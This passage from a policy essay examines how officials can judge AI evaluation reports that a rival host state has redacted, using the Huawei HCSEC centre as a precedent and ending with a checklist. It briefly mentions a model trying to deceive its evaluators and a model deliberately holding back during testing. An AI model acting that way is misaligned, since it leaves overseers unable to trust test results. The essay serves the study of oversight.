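The centre's record is good evidence that Huawei was not suppressing bad news at random. The 2018 and 2019 reports were both unfavourable, and the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's products during 2020. If Huawei had been able to block half of all unfavourable reports, chosen at random, the chance that all three would appear is

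(1/2)^3 = 12.5%.

If it had been able to block nine in ten, the chance would be one in a thousand. But a company might tolerate embarrassing reports and block only a disastrous one.

The safeguards mattered more than Huawei's goodwill. The engineers needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and sent their results directly to the network operators. GCHQ checked their work by doing its own technical work. Huawei also had a commercial reason to cooperate. The Intelligence and Security Committee pointed out that the company wanted to prove to other governments that it was trustworthy.

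The centre was more credible on careless engineering than on sabotage. GCHQ's cyber security arm did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects, and the large number of ordinary mistakes supports that view. But GCHQ had told the committee that nobody could read more than a million lines of code and be confident of finding everything. Engineers who find hundreds of accidental flaws could still miss a carefully hidden one. In terms of the earlier example, their detection rate was high for careless mistakes but unknown for deliberate flaws.

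Huawei could also limit the centre's work without altering a report. In 2020 it delivered six of nine requested hardware items late, though the board found that this did not affect the centre's work. The board was more concerned that a contractual matter, arising from uncertainty over a new telecoms law, had in practice limited the government's choice of which products the centre tested. It insisted that this choice belonged to the government alone.

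### Why a rival state would not offer these terms

The Banbury centre belonged to Huawei, a Chinese company, but it was in Britain, so its engineers were subject to British law. New staff had to sign the Official Secrets Act. If Huawei had tried to punish an engineer for a damaging finding, the engineer could have asked the British government for help. By contrast, an evaluator in a rival state's secure site is subject to the host's laws and needs the host's permission to leave with any papers.

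Britain was also the customer, and Huawei needed the government's approval to keep selling there. In July 2020 the government restricted those sales, partly because it expected new American sanctions to make it harder for the centre to give enough assurance about some products. A state that develops a secret model for its own use loses no business if the evaluator's government remains suspicious.

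It also helped that the centre's staff, who completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 alone, had years to notice that code was missing. An evaluator visiting for a few weeks might never discover such a gap.

The most important difference is that Huawei had no right to review the centre's findings before the British government saw them, whereas the host of an evaluation between rivals reads everything first. Officials should therefore not cite the Huawei centre as proof that release review works. It is better evidence for putting the evaluator's government in charge of the final report, though a rival host will probably refuse this arrangement.

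Some of the centre's practices could still be useful between rivals. An agreement can require a log of late deliveries and a published list of what an audit left out, and it can let the evaluator choose the tests. Officials can also lower their level of assurance when evidence is missing, as the board does. A cleared report that nobody can fully check might then support "limited assurance" instead of a verdict of safe or dangerous.

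### What evaluators remember

Release review covers the documents and files evaluators take home, but not what they remember. An evaluator who has read a transcript can later describe it to an official in another country, and the host cannot prevent this.

Evaluators can easily remember a score, the gist of a training method, or the fact that the model tried to deceive them, so an oral briefing can disclose exactly what the host removed from the report.

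The two governments could agree to ban such briefings, but the host could not enforce the ban, and evaluators who work for their government would find it hard to refuse to answer their superiors. If the agreement doesn't cover briefings, an evaluator who gives an ordinary one may later be accused of spying. Openly permitting a limited briefing would be better. Evaluators could tell a few named officials their conclusions, how confident they are, and whether the cuts made the report misleading, but would not pass on technical secrets from the agreed list. The host could not enforce this limit either, but honest evaluators would have a clear rule and the host would know what to expect.

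A sensible host will assume that the evaluator's government may hear about anything the evaluator sees, so it will protect its most important secrets by keeping them from the evaluator. This makes limits on access more important than later redactions. Redactions may then affect what the government can prove more than what it knows. An official may know from a conversation that the model completed 24 of 60 tasks, but have no document to show an ally, a parliament or the host.

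Memory is also unreliable, so the government should debrief evaluators within a day or two of their return. An official should interview them separately, before they discuss the visit with each other or reread the cleared report. Each evaluator should say which events they saw and which they inferred, and estimate the chance that the model has the dangerous ability. If two evaluators independently remember the same score, they are probably remembering it correctly.

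The official can then compare the answers with the report. If three evaluators put the chance at around 60%, but colleagues who have read only the report put it at 10%, either the cuts removed something important or the evaluators wrote too cautiously. The official should ask the evaluators which it was.

A private evaluator's contract may forbid even a confidential briefing, so the government should read the contract before relying on one. If the evaluator cannot give a briefing, the official has to judge the report by its text and marks alone.

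### Evidence the host did not review

Some evidence never goes through the host. Wasil and colleagues separate checks that need the inspected state's permission, such as visits to data centres, from those that need little or none. The second kind includes satellite images, estimates of electricity use, customs records, financial transactions and information from whistleblowers.

Measurements from a distance can help the government judge whether the host showed the evaluator its best model. If a site uses far more electricity than the declared work requires, the host may have trained a stronger model there. Wasil and colleagues caution that rough energy measurements may detect only large violations. None of the measurements from a distance can show whether a model is able to design a weapon.

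People can reveal more about the model itself. Baker and colleagues consider staff interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence as separate ways to check compliance without new technology. They are unsure how well any of these would work, because a state might rely on a few loyal employees who lie well.

An independent clue can still change the estimate considerably. In the earlier example, a marked report left the odds that the model has the ability at 264 to 280, a chance of about 49%. Suppose an informant then says the model has the ability, and that such a report is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 528 to 280, a chance of about 65%. If the informant has only heard a rumour about the cuts, this calculation is invalid because the official is counting the same evidence twice.

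### Questions to ask about any cleared report

An official with a cleared report and an hour to question the evaluator could start with these:

1. Who could change the text, and who had the last word? The official should read the clause itself.
2. Would a bad result have reached us? If the host could have hidden it without a trace, a clean report is worth little. It helps to know whether this host has ever let a damaging finding through.
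3. Does every cut have a mark, and how often do honest hosts make similar cuts? Without some idea of the second figure, the official cannot tell how suspicious a mark is.
4. Does the evaluator say whether the cuts mattered, and could the host influence that statement?
5. Which model did the evaluator test, and how do we know that the host has no better one?
6. What did the evaluator ask for and not receive? Late or incomplete records belong in the answer, even if the host eventually supplied them.
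7. How likely was the test to find the ability? The official should ask for a number, including an allowance for a model that holds back on purpose.
8. Who pays the evaluators, and who decides whether they return? The official should ask about bonuses, future contracts and invitations as well as salaries.
9. Could the evaluators speak freely at home? The official needs to know whom they may brief, what they may say, and what they or their employer would lose by saying it.
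10. Do memory and oral briefings escape the review? If they do, somebody should have debriefed the evaluators already, and the official should ask where their accounts differ from the report.
11. Is there any evidence that the host neither supplied nor reviewed?
12. Would we act differently if the chance were 20% instead of 8%? If not, the government can accept the report and save its bargaining power for another dispute. If it would, the official should ask for a reading of the full text at the secure site, or for another visit, before advising a minister to rely on the report.
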